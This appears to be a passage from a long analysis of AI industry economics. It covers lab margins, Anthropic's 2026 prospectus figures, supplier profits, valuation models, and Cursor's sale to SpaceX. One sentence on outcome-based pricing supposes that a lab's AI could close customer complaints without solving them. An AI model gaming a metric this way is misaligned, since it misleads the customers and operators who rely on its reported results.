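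By Nicolas's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86% of companies' spending on AI in 2026, up from 67% a year earlier. Under Bertrand's theory, even two labs would compete their profits away if their models were equally good and they had enough computing. The real labs may do better, because both can charge high prices if their models suit different customers or computing is scarce. Anthropic's high margin is evidence that at least one of Bertrand's conditions does not hold yet.

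A lab can also lead for years and make little profit if it spends all its revenue on the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain EMI's failure this way. They see one way that leading could become easier over time, which is that coding tools, like Google's search engine, might improve as more people use them. But the data that would improve an AI model is often stored on customers' own servers, and companies' contracts usually forbid the labs to train on it.

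Narayanan and Kapur disagree with Nicolas less than it seems, because they describe different periods. Narayanan and Kapur predict what will happen once bigger training runs stop producing much better models. Nicolas describes a market in which a better model arrives every few weeks. The leader can charge more than cost while that continues, but once it stops, the followers catch up and the leader has no better model to sell.

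### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures for the AI market. They depend on whether customers can replace one model with another and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Future | Interchangeable models? | Expensive to build? | Who gains, apart from chip and computing providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Application companies |
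| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Some application companies |
| Big AI | No | Yes | Frontier labs and big technology companies |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general work | No | Firms with private data and close ties to an industry |

Chip and computing providers gain in all four outcomes. Gahntz thinks only the Big AI outcome could justify the frontier labs' valuations. That outcome is bad for application companies, which would depend on a few powerful suppliers that might also enter their markets.

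In Brent Crude AI, named after a standard grade of oil, only a few very rich companies can produce models, but the models are all alike. According to Bertrand's theory, even so few sellers would make good profits only if they were short of capacity. Oil producers can earn large profits partly because each has a limited number of wells. The equivalent limit in AI is the supply of computing power.

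Translation and other routine work already resemble the Generic AI future, since many cheap models can do the job. Difficult programming is closer to the Big AI future, since customers pay several times as much for one of a few models. Narayanan and Kapur mention the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who similarly expects customers doing the most advanced work to pay large premiums while everyone else uses open models.

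The routine part of the market may take share from frontier models. Tunguz reports that frontier models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August 2026 to the mid-40s as companies chose smaller, cheaper models by default. If this shift continues, the labs would have to fund their research from a smaller share of the work, by charging more for that work or selling other things.

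## Who earns the money in AI now, and what investors need

Anthropic reports that it charges customers almost seven times what it costs to serve them, but it made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Either side of the argument about who profits from AI can therefore cite its accounts.

### From revenue to net loss

Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November, in an updated prospectus for its planned IPO. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Costs were $17.5 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion of that.

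| Stage | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 100% |
| Left after all computing and infrastructure | 7.1 | 42% |
| Left after other costs, except pay in shares and charitable donations | 2.5 | 15% |
| Operating result | −0.6 | −3% |
| Net result | −23.3 | −137% |

Anthropic's net loss is a poor measure of how its business is doing, because about $21.9 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which are loans that investors can turn into shares. When Anthropic's estimated value rises, the value of what it owes these investors also rises, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though it pays nobody.

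*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for the loss. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. It would have broken even if the short-term computing had cost 11% less.

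Research is the main reason a high gross margin and an operating loss can go together. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic put the cost of providing its services at $4.8 billion but spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. At least $14 billion, or 42% of revenue, therefore went on something other than serving paying customers, presumably mostly training and research, plus free use of Claude. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* treats the gross margin as an answer to the doubters. The margin does answer anyone who thought Anthropic sold tokens at a loss, but it leaves out the cost of developing the next model, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubted that a lab can ever stop paying that cost.

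Anthropic's finances have improved very fast, though not steadily. Early in 2025 it earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, training included. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 per dollar (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*) and had an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it earned $1.72 per dollar. Price cuts and contract discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

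Anthropic's results look better in cash than in profit, partly because pay in shares and donation charges don't use cash. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable on similar grounds and points out that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. By that measure, it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money to build a business that they valued at $965 billion in May.

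### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. That is 38 cents of revenue per dollar of cost. Anthropic's figure was 36 cents in 2025 and 96 cents in the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI's revenue has since grown several-fold, to an annual pace not far below Anthropic's. It still expected heavy losses in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported on a private presentation with a projected cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026–2030. Both companies' prospects would have looked poor based on 2025, but based on 2026 they have to be judged separately.

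The labs' revenues are also hard to compare. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud service and Amazon keeps $16, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $16 cost (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). A lab that counts only what it receives would record $84. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies, whose fees were about 16% of those sales. The fees were therefore about 8% of its total revenue, which is small but enough to change which of two labs ranks higher when their revenues are close.

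### What the suppliers earn

In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it earned on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, which was more than OpenAI received from all its customers.

The largest suppliers were already very profitable a year ago. Nvidia made a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC kept about 46% of its revenue as net profit, and Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on sales of $33.0 billion. Some of this profit came from outside AI, since TSMC also makes phone chips and most cloud customers run ordinary software. But no frontier lab that sells mainly AI has come close to such margins.

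Some of this profit depends on investors' hopes for the labs. When OpenAI spends far more than its customers pay it, investors cover the difference, and the suppliers book the money as sales. If those investors lost confidence, the suppliers would lose a customer. Several suppliers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also own shares in the labs, and those shares would lose value too.

Smaller suppliers can look profitable or unprofitable depending on the measure. CoreWeave, which buys chips and rents them out, had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that its adjusted profit was 62% of revenue before interest, tax and depreciation, which is the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming outdated. Subtracting depreciation reduced this to 6%. CoreWeave also borrows heavily, and after interest it lost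 $709 million. It may do better as older contracts end, because its equipment now earns about $9 million a year per megawatt of power, while new contracts of four or five years bring in $20–25 million.

Anthropic has promised suppliers far more than it has paid them so far. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total about $895 billion and run as late as 2045. About half of that is due before 2031, and $69.8 billion is due within 12 months of September 2026. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so its sales have to grow to cover the coming year's payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in other computing payments.

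Customers have promised much less in return, with Anthropic's contracts for future sales worth $13.8 billion at the end of September. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, highlights this mismatch because a fall in demand would immediately reduce Anthropic's margins while its bills stayed the same.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis are less worried. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* ("SemiAnalysis reads Anthropic's prospectus"), by 许, summarises a discussion they held in late October, before Anthropic published the full total. They compared Anthropic's commitments of about $500 billion with its annual sales of $80 billion, a ratio of about six. OpenAI had at one stage promised $1.4 trillion, 70 times its annual sales of $20 billion. They also noted that Anthropic can leave some contracts at 90 days' notice. With the full total, Anthropic's ratio is about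 11, and the exit clauses may not help much. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion in commitments then known, or had to pay for them regardless of use.

### Dividing the profit between the layers

Tunguz, whose firm Theory Ventures invests in start-ups, has tried to estimate each layer's share of the industry's gross profit. He converts every price into dollars per watt of power per year. Electricity costs about $0.80, a data-centre landlord charges about $2, CoreWeave charges about $9, and a company that runs AI models for others charges $15. An application company that uses the models and has a 40% gross margin would then charge $25.

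Each layer's gross profit is its price minus the price of the layer below. The $25 total includes gross profits of $10, or 40%, for the application company, $7 for CoreWeave and $6 for the company that runs the models.

Tunguz's result that applications take 40% of the gross profit follows directly from his assumption that they have a 40% gross margin. Because he treats the whole cost of electricity as the power plant's profit, the layers' gross profits add up to the final price, and the application company's share always equals its gross margin. At a 20% margin, with nothing else changed, it would get 20%.

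Tunguz's figure for the model layer is for a company that runs a model at a 40% gross margin, well below that of a frontier lab like Anthropic. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic earns more than $60 million a year per megawatt used for inference, up from about $16 million a year earlier. If the computing costs $9 of that $60 per watt, the gross margin is 85%, which matches Anthropic's accounts. An application company that paid the $60 and kept a 40% margin would charge $100.

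| Layer | Tunguz's split | Application margin of 20% | Frontier lab charging $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Data centre | 5% | 6% | 1% |
| Computing rental | 28% | 37% | 7% |
| Running the model | 24% | 32% | 51% |
| Application | 40% | 20% | 40% |

These shares leave out two large costs, one of which is chips. CoreWeave's depreciation is about half its revenue, so counting it would cut the company's $7 to a little over $2, or about 12% of the remaining profit in Tunguz's split. Much of that depreciation is money CoreWeave has already paid for chips, and the split leaves out Nvidia, the main beneficiary.

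The other missing cost is research. Anthropic spends at least 42% of its revenue on computing for other purposes. If a lab spends 42%, its $51 in the last column falls to about $26, less than the application company's $40, before either has paid its staff. A reader can therefore get almost any ranking of the layers by choosing the application company's margin and which costs to count.

Outside estimates of companies' margins have also been far off. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) used data on the company's computing to estimate its second-quarter gross margin at about 44%, compared with 85% in the accounts. Part of the gap probably arose because training is hard to separate from serving customers without the company's own figures.

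### The application companies

Application companies are the hardest layer to measure because most of the new ones are private, and established software firms sell AI features together with older products. Two figures give a rough idea of what application companies earn as a group, but they seem to conflict.

In spring 2026, The Information ran the headline *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. If the 89% refers to the yearly sales pace the two labs had announced by May, about $71 billion combined, all other AI start-ups together had about $9 billion. How much that proves depends on which companies count as start-ups. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce sell some of the most widely used AI applications but are not start-ups under any ordinary definition. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell applications, so the 89% is the two companies' share, not the model layer's. It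 is good evidence that independent application start-ups were small next to the labs in early 2026.

The other figure, which Peterson cites, is a forecast by the research firm Gartner that customers will spend $1.04 trillion on AI software and services in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized sales of roughly $150 billion in the autumn, if Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for Anthropic is right. That would be about 14% of Gartner's total, leaving most of the spending to other companies. But Gartner may count the same money twice when one business sells to another, and when a company adds an AI assistant to an existing product, most of the price may be for the original product.

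Neither figure shows profit. Older companies give some idea of how much revenue a mature application business can keep. Peterson calculates that ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, kept 34.5% of its 2025 revenue as cash after buying equipment. Accenture, which sells consulting and other services, kept 15.6%. Subtracting the shares they gave to staff lowers the figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. Software companies can serve an extra customer cheaply, while service companies need more people, so how much the new application companies can keep depends heavily on which kind they turn out to be.

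These margins don't show the return on capital for investors in AI applications, which also depends on what they paid for their shares.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn

For the two labs, Peterson works backwards from the price. He takes the values that investors put on them, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, and asks how much yearly revenue would justify them ten years later. His formula is

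*λP* = the sum over years 1 to 10 of *R*ₜ*m*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ, plus *q* × *R*₁₀*m*₁₀(1 + *g*) / [(*r* − *g*)(1 + *r*)¹⁰]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main case |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | The price investors put on the company | $852 billion or $965 billion |
| *λ* | The share of that price which the business has to justify | 1 |
| *R*ₜ | Revenue in year *t*, growing by the same percentage each year | Starts from a yearly pace of $24 billion or $47 billion |
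| *m*ₜ | Cash margin, the share of revenue left after all operating costs, tax and investment | Rises in equal steps from −10% to 25% |
| *r* | The yearly return investors want | 15% |
| *g* | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% |
| *q* | The weight given to cash earned after year ten | 1 |

The unknown is *R*₁₀, the revenue in year ten. The first part of the formula adds up the cash from each of the ten years, reduced because investors have to wait for it. Someone who wants 15% a year will pay about 25 cents today for a dollar that arrives in ten years. The second part is the value of all the cash after year ten.

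For investors to earn 15% a year, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion in revenue in year ten, which means growing 49% a year. In the first year, revenue would be about $36 billion and the margin −6.5%, for a loss of about $2.3 billion. The margin would turn positive in year three and reach 25% in year ten, producing $330 billion in cash that year. If that annual cash then grew 2% a year forever, it would be worth about $2.6 trillion in year ten (330 × 1.02 / 0.13). Investors who want 15% a year would pay about $640 billion for it today, three-quarters of the $852 billion.

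The same calculation gives $1.47 trillion for Anthropic, which would have to grow 41% a year, so together the two need $2.79 trillion. Anthropic has grown much faster than that so far. Starting from Sacra's estimate of $80 billion at the end of October, it would need to grow about 35% a year to reach the target on time.

Peterson also tries more favorable assumptions, in which investors accept a 10% annual return and the margin reaches 40%. The two companies then need a combined $733 billion a year.

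### What drives the range

The gap between $2.79 trillion and $733 billion comes from changing the return that investors want and the margin, and the return matters more. Peterson assumes that customers worldwide will spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. The last column below shows the share of that spending the two labs would need.

| Return wanted | Final cash margin | Other change | Revenue needed by both labs in year ten | Share of $5 trillion |
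|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | None (main case) | $2.79 trillion | 55.8% |
| 10% | 25% | None | $1.21 trillion | 24.2% |
| 15% | 40% | None | $1.68 trillion | 33.5% |
| 10% | 40% | None (kinder case) | $0.73 trillion | 14.7% |
| 15% | 15% | None | $4.85 trillion | 96.9% |
| 15% | 25% | Half the weight on cash after year ten | $4.56 trillion | 91.1% |
| 15% | 25% | Newer prices: $1.43 trillion and $2 trillion | $5.37 trillion | 107.4% |
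| 10% | 40% | Newer prices | $1.41 trillion | 28.3% |

The required return matters because most of the value lies far in the future. If a company generates a dollar of cash in year ten, all the cash after that year adds about $1.94 to today's price at a 15% return and about $4.92 at 10%. The rows can also be read in reverse, from revenue to return. If OpenAI and Anthropic reach $1.21 trillion in revenue with a 25% margin, investors who bought at those prices earn 10% a year instead of 15%, so missing the main target would mean a lower return but not necessarily a loss.

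Doubling the starting revenue lowers the requirement by only 2–3%, because the cash from the early years is small either way. Heavy early losses matter more. If OpenAI runs the $278 billion deficit it reportedly projected, its own target rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

Anthropic's accounts are more useful for checking the margin than the other assumptions, though they don't settle it. Its operations generated cash equal to 20% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which looks close to the 25% in the main case. But Peterson's margin also subtracts investment in buildings and equipment, and Anthropic is building up its own infrastructure and has yet to pay most of its computing bill.

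The size of the market is also an assumption. In the main case, the two labs would need 27.9% of the market if spending were $10 trillion, and an impossible 139.5% if it were $2 trillion. They now have roughly 14% of Gartner's total. In the more favorable case, they would have to keep that share while the market grows nearly fivefold. In the main case, the market would have to grow as much and their share would have to quadruple.

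For Anthropic alone, PitchBook estimates that a $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345–450 billion as early as 2030, with a gross margin of 40–50%. Peterson's more lenient case requires $386 billion, but not until year ten. Reuters reported that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028, so its revenue would have to roughly double by 2030 to meet PitchBook's figure.

### What would be left for later application companies

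Peterson splits the labs' share of the market into two factors. The first, *c*, is the fraction of customers' spending that reaches any model provider, and the second, *s*, is the fraction of that money that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the law-firm example, the customer paid $20 and the lab received $6, so *c* is 30%. If the whole market worked like that, the main case would be impossible, because OpenAI and Anthropic would need 55.8% of the spending and all model providers together would receive only 30%. The kinder case would still work if the two labs took about half of what model providers earn.

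At a 15% return and a 25% margin, the labs' valuations make sense only if they collect more than half of what customers spend on AI, leaving application companies, other labs and established software firms to share the rest. If most of the money goes to later application companies instead, the labs are overpriced unless investors accept much lower returns or the market grows far beyond $5 trillion.

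A lab can raise *c* by selling finished products and services directly, since it then receives the customer's whole payment. But services tend to have lower margins, and with a final margin of 15%, the two labs would need 96.9% of the market. The services business would also have to be very large. Peterson notes that one the size of Accenture would supply only about 3% of the yearly cash that either lab needs in the main case.

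The exercise is not a forecast that the labs will reach these targets, or that application companies will gain if the labs miss them. Investors may have paid too much. If competition pushes down the price of AI products as well as tokens, customers keep the money and the $5 trillion market never appears. The 44% of spending left over in the main case, $2.2 trillion a year, is revenue, and the companies that receive it must pay for staff, computing and sales from it.

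Today's accounts are even less informative about companies that do not exist yet. Google had no revenue when Netscape and Microsoft were competing over browsers. The small sales of independent application start-ups in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that later ones will do badly. But nobody can buy shares in these future companies now, and investors who later fund hundreds of them will also pay for the ones that fail. Even if the successful ones become very profitable, the average return could be lower than what an early investor in Anthropic has made on paper.

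## Whether the labs can become the application companies

OpenAI and Anthropic might need more than half of all customer spending on AI for their investors to earn 15% a year, and they are unlikely to get that much by selling tokens to application companies. If the labs can take the best application markets for themselves, later application companies would gain little even if token prices fell to cost.

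Suppliers in other industries have tried this with mixed results. IBM successfully moved into services as computers became interchangeable. Telephone companies spent years trying to do more than carry other firms' data, but Narayanan and Kapur note that they failed.

### What the labs sell and own

In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Early that year Anthropic still earned most of its money by selling access to its models, but its programming tool, Claude Code, was growing very fast.

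Subscriptions alone would not justify the labs' valuations. Peterson imagines OpenAI with 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats, about four times and eleven times the February figures. At his benchmark prices, they would bring in $52.8 billion a year, which is 4% of the $1.32 trillion OpenAI needs in his main case and 15% of the $347 billion it needs in his more favorable one. The rest would have to come from much heavier use or from other kinds of business.

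OpenAI has started selling advertising, and its pilot reached annualized revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic have also moved into consulting. In May 2026 each announced a separate company that sends engineers into medium-sized businesses to rebuild their work around AI. According to Rivaton's *Who will solve the AI productivity puzzle?* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly raising $4 billion from 19 investors for its venture, and Anthropic $1.5 billion. Rivaton, who runs a European technology company, takes this as an admission that tokens alone do not change how a firm works.

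What a lab earns from a business depends on the financial claim it holds.

| Business | What the lab holds | What it can earn |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Claude Code | Full ownership | Customers' payments, less partners' fees |
| OpenAI's advertising | Full ownership | Advertisers' payments |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | Majority ownership | Profit left after the outside investors' minimum return |
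| Anthropic's services company, with Blackstone and others | Reportedly a minority stake, for about $300 million | A share of the profit |
| Thrive Holdings (accounting and IT services) | An OpenAI stake of undisclosed size | A share of the profit, or a gain if it sells |
| Japanese venture with SoftBank | Half, for OpenAI | A share of the profit |
| Coefficient Bio (biotechnology) | Full ownership, for Anthropic | Nothing yet from medicines |
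| Ginkgo's mixture for making proteins | No claim that OpenAI has disclosed | Unknown |

The labs would get less from the services ventures than the ventures' size suggests. If such a company reached $10 billion in annual sales and kept 12.6% of that as cash after the cost of staff shares, as Accenture does, a lab with a 30% stake would be entitled to about $380 million a year. Anthropic needs about $367 billion a year in Peterson's main case. OpenAI owns most of its venture, but Axios reported that it had promised the outside investors a return of at least 17.5%. On $4 billion, that is at least $700 million, and it is unclear from the public terms whether OpenAI owes it once or every year.

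The labs' work in biology could be worth more, but its value is harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the American company Ginkgo ran in an automated laboratory, which cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on this work, and OpenAI gets no share of the sales unless it negotiated a royalty. Anthropic instead reportedly bought a biology company, Coefficient Bio, for $400 million in April 2026. If that team finds a drug, Anthropic will own it, but it will also have to pay for the trials, most of which fail.

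### What stops customers from leaving

Owning a product helps a lab only if customers cannot easily replace it. Suppose a law firm reviews 10,000 contracts a year with a lab's product, and moving to a rival would cost it $100,000 in lost files and retraining. If the firm plans two years ahead, that cost comes to $5 per review, so the lab can charge up to $5 more per review than an equally good rival. But labs that expect this profit have a reason to attract new customers with low introductory prices, which offset some of it.

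Narayanan and Kapur describe several ways labs might tie customers to their products. Stored data and workflows are probably the most powerful. A product gradually collects a customer's documents, past conversations and custom instructions, and a rival's product would start without them. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, is supposed to act like a colleague. An assistant that worked with every team would learn things nobody in the company had written down, and the company might find it almost impossible to stop using it. Narayanan and Kapur expect many companies to resist such assistants for this reason. The labs also mostly cannot reach the most useful records, which are in other firms' systems, such as Salesforce and SAP. A lab could supply the agents that connect those systems, but if the agents follow open standards, customers could switch to another lab's.

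Ecosystems have done little for the labs so far. Windows became more valuable as more developers wrote programs for it. OpenAI tried something similar with its GPT Store, a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, but it was unsuccessful. The plugins for Claude are too simple to keep customers from leaving. Network effects would be stronger if customers let a lab train on their private data, because each customer would then improve the product for the next one. Companies have been reluctant to allow this, but a lab may need only one willing company in each industry to get started, and it can offer that company a good price.

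Labs can also try to keep customers through contracts with multi-year commitments, minimum spending and prepaid credits. Anthropic has done little of this, and its contracts for future sales amount to less than three months of revenue. Before signing, large buyers tend to demand the right to take their data elsewhere, and competition authorities can easily spot a restrictive contract.

Habits are harder to measure. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to its manner protested until the company brought it back. People may also forget how to do a task without help, or learn skills that work with only one product. With writing or advice, buyers often cannot tell which of two good models did better, so they may stay with a name they trust, as many people do with lawyers. Software developers are less attached to particular models, as their quick switching on OpenRouter showed.

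Once customers are unlikely to leave, a lab could charge for results instead of tokens, such as by charging a fee for each customer complaint its AI resolves. Its revenue would then no longer depend on the price of tokens. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wants revenue to grow with the value of the AI's work. But the labs cannot yet measure most results well enough to charge for them. With a fee per complaint, for example, a customer could combine several complaints into one, and the lab's AI could close complaints without solving them.

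### Who controls what the models need

Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to find their protection close to the customer. Two years earlier, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), had also applied Teece's theory to AI, but looked mainly at what a company needs in order to build and run a model. They listed six complementary assets:

- computing power
- the systems that serve a model to millions of people
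- training data that others cannot get
- expertise in safety and regulation
- influence over the tests that buyers use to compare models
- feedback from users that improves the model

They predicted that a few large companies would control these assets and that newcomers would be confined to applications, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google.

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 let Azoulay and his colleagues test whether secrecy would protect the leaders. Meta had offered the model only to people who applied for access. Within about a week somebody posted the weights online, and in the following month researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and elsewhere released improved versions. By the end of the year, almost 30% of the language models from start-ups and universities descended from LLaMA. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that companies could not reliably control access to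 their models, but that the other assets might still leave a few firms in charge. They thought the best hope for competition was a "rogue" giant that gave its models away. Meta seemed to want that role, but they doubted it would continue.

Much of this has held up. Two labs take most of what companies spend on AI, and Meta has largely left it to Chinese developers to give models away. The prediction was least accurate about who would lead, because the two leaders are young companies that rent most of their computing power. They have still had to share the gains with the owners of that computing power. Google, for instance, has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in return for a stake, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft sever their exclusive relationship* (2026), and also supplies it with computing power.

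Teece's theory therefore does not settle who will profit from AI. Cloud companies and chip makers should gain most if computing power is the scarce asset, and application companies should gain most if access to customers is. Azoulay and his colleagues saw the application layer as a subordinate position, while those who expect application companies to win see it as the best one.

### How Cursor grew and why it sold

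Cursor, a code editor in which AI writes and changes software, is the best test so far because it grew very large on other companies' models. Au Yeung (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that annualised sales at its maker, Anysphere, rose from $100 million to $1 billion in 2025. They had reached $2.7 billion by the following spring.

Cursor kept almost none of this money. The Information reported that its gross margin was minus 23% in the quarter ending January 2026, so for every $100 customers paid, it spent $123 serving them. The true margin may have been lower, because The Information also reported that Cursor counted part of its computing bill as marketing. Most of the losses came from individual programmers who paid a fixed subscription and used the tool heavily, according to Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital. Large companies paid partly by use and were more profitable.

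Much of the money went to Anthropic, which was also Cursor's toughest competitor. Anthropic sold Claude Code for up to $200 a month, and The Decoder reported that one subscriber might use as much as $5,000 of computing a month. Cursor could not match that offer because it had to buy its models from Anthropic.

Cursor responded by training its own model, Composer, which it launched in October 2025. It had only about 20 AI researchers, but they could start from open-weight models that other companies had paid to develop. By April 2026 its gross margin was slightly positive, though it still lost money on individual subscribers. Sacra attributes the positive margin to Composer and to sending more requests to cheaper models.

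On 21 April 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX announced that it would either buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion for joint work. SpaceX owns the lab that makes the Grok models. In June it chose to buy, paying entirely in its own shares, and the sale closed on 14 August. Cursor said the deal gave it the computing power to build models that were better and cheaper to run. The two companies had already trained Grok 4.5 together.

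Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. Its contract allowed it to cancel after a change of owner, and it said Musk's companies had broken agreements before. Anthropic had similarly cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 after news that OpenAI planned to buy it. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic (Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, 2026), so the loss would have been small. OpenAI later extended the deadline without giving a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

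SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November, though the product still offers models from Anthropic and Google as well as open-weight ones. Ehsan (2026) points out in *The Cursor Name Is Gone* that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. A name taken from one lab's model may make it harder to keep those developers.

### Whether Cursor won

Cursor's customers probably generated far more profit for the labs than for Cursor. Suppose Cursor spent $95 of every $100 in revenue on tokens and kept $5. If its supplier earned the same gross margin as Anthropic, between 65% and 85%, the supplier kept $62 to $81. The claim about application companies predicts the opposite, and this happened while the labs were still short of computing power.

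The same figures help explain the price. A company that owns both the editor and an equally good model pays only the cost of running the model, so it could keep $67 to $86 of the $100. SpaceX could therefore afford to pay much more for Cursor than the business was worth on its own. But it will get that margin only if programmers accept Grok in place of Claude.

Cursor's investors and founders did very well, at least on paper. The price was 30 times Cursor's annualised sales when SpaceX announced the option. From the closing date to the end of September, Cursor added $608 million to SpaceX's revenue, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* ("Cursor is renamed Grok Build", 2026). That is about $4.6 billion a year, which makes the price 13 times annualised sales. But the sellers received SpaceX shares, not cash. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) valued SpaceX's main business at about $1.5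 trillion when the expected flotation price was $2 trillion, and called the difference a premium for its AI story. If PitchBook was right, Cursor's owners were paid in overpriced shares, and their gain depends on when they sell.

How well Cursor did therefore depends on the measure. It earned hardly any profit, gave its investors an excellent return on paper, and stayed independent for only a few years. It resembles Alder, the invented lab that lost money every year and then sold for four times what its investors had put in.

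The sale reverses the battery pattern in one respect. In the battery industry, buyers took over failed or struggling developers such as Moli and A123 for a fraction of what investors had spent. Here SpaceX, which makes models, paid $60 billion for Cursor, which used them. That transferred wealth from the lab's shareholders to Cursor's, which supports the claim that application companies will gain more than the labs, though people who make that claim rarely mention the transfer. SpaceX was also an unusual buyer, because its own models trailed the leaders and it had spare computing power to rent out. Anthropic and Google rented some of it, and Anthropic may have accounted for almost a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic already had Claude Code and did not need to buy Cursor to reach programmers.

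### Companies that kept their distance

Peterson contrasts Ginkgo with Figure, the robot maker that replaced OpenAI's models with its own in February 2025. Ginkgo's laboratory could carry out experiments that GPT-5 suggested, and neither company needed to know much about the other's work. Figure could not divide the work as easily because it had to keep adjusting its AI to its robots. A lab will probably keep customers like Ginkgo and lose customers like Figure, but it can't easily earn more than the price of the tokens from either.

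Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is a better comparison with Cursor, because a lawyer's work is mostly text and general models are good at it. OpenAI's start-up fund was one of its first investors, and Harvey started with OpenAI's models before adding Anthropic's and Google's in 2025. In December of that year, investors valued Harvey at $8 billion, and it was still independent. Law firms have confidential files and strict duties to their clients, which may give a specialist more protection than Cursor had. But like Cursor, Harvey buys models from labs that could sell directly to its customers. Its high valuation is not evidence of profit, and if Harvey succeeds, OpenAI's fund will share in the gains.

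Application start-ups that failed after a lab added the same feature to its own product are much harder to find, so Harvey and Figure are weak evidence of how the average application start-up fares.

### Microsoft and Google

OpenAI and Anthropic have to win customers that Microsoft and Google already have. Microsoft sells office software to a large share of the world's companies, and Google has its search engine, the Chrome browser, Android phones and its own office package. Both also own models and data centres. Customers need a new budget for a separate product from Anthropic, but not for an assistant bundled with their office software. Azoulay and his colleagues add that whoever owns the browser can make its own model the default and use the user's location or browsing history to improve the answers.

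Rivaton describes something similar in China. In March 2026 a free, open-source AI agent called OpenClaw became popular with the general public there. Within days Tencent connected its own versions to the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance and Alibaba released competing products. Anyone could get the software, so the companies competed to have their own versions already installed for users.

Microsoft and Google also gain when the independent labs do well. OpenAI must pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a limit, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Narayanan's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks such alliances between labs and cloud companies will do more than the labs' own products to make it hard for customers to switch.

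But distribution does not guarantee that an assistant is worth much. Rivaton cites a six-month experiment in which researchers gave 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft's Copilot. The workers spent less time on email but as much as before in meetings, and they completed about the same number and kind of tasks. They used most of the time they saved to work fewer evenings. That helped the workers but gave their employers little reason to pay extra for the assistant. The experiment does not cover newer agents that carry out whole tasks.

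An assistant that customers regard as free may also earn Microsoft very little. It could still be worthwhile if it stops customers from switching to another office package, but then AI would mainly protect profits Microsoft already had. OpenAI reached the public with a chatbot before Google did, despite Google's billions of users.

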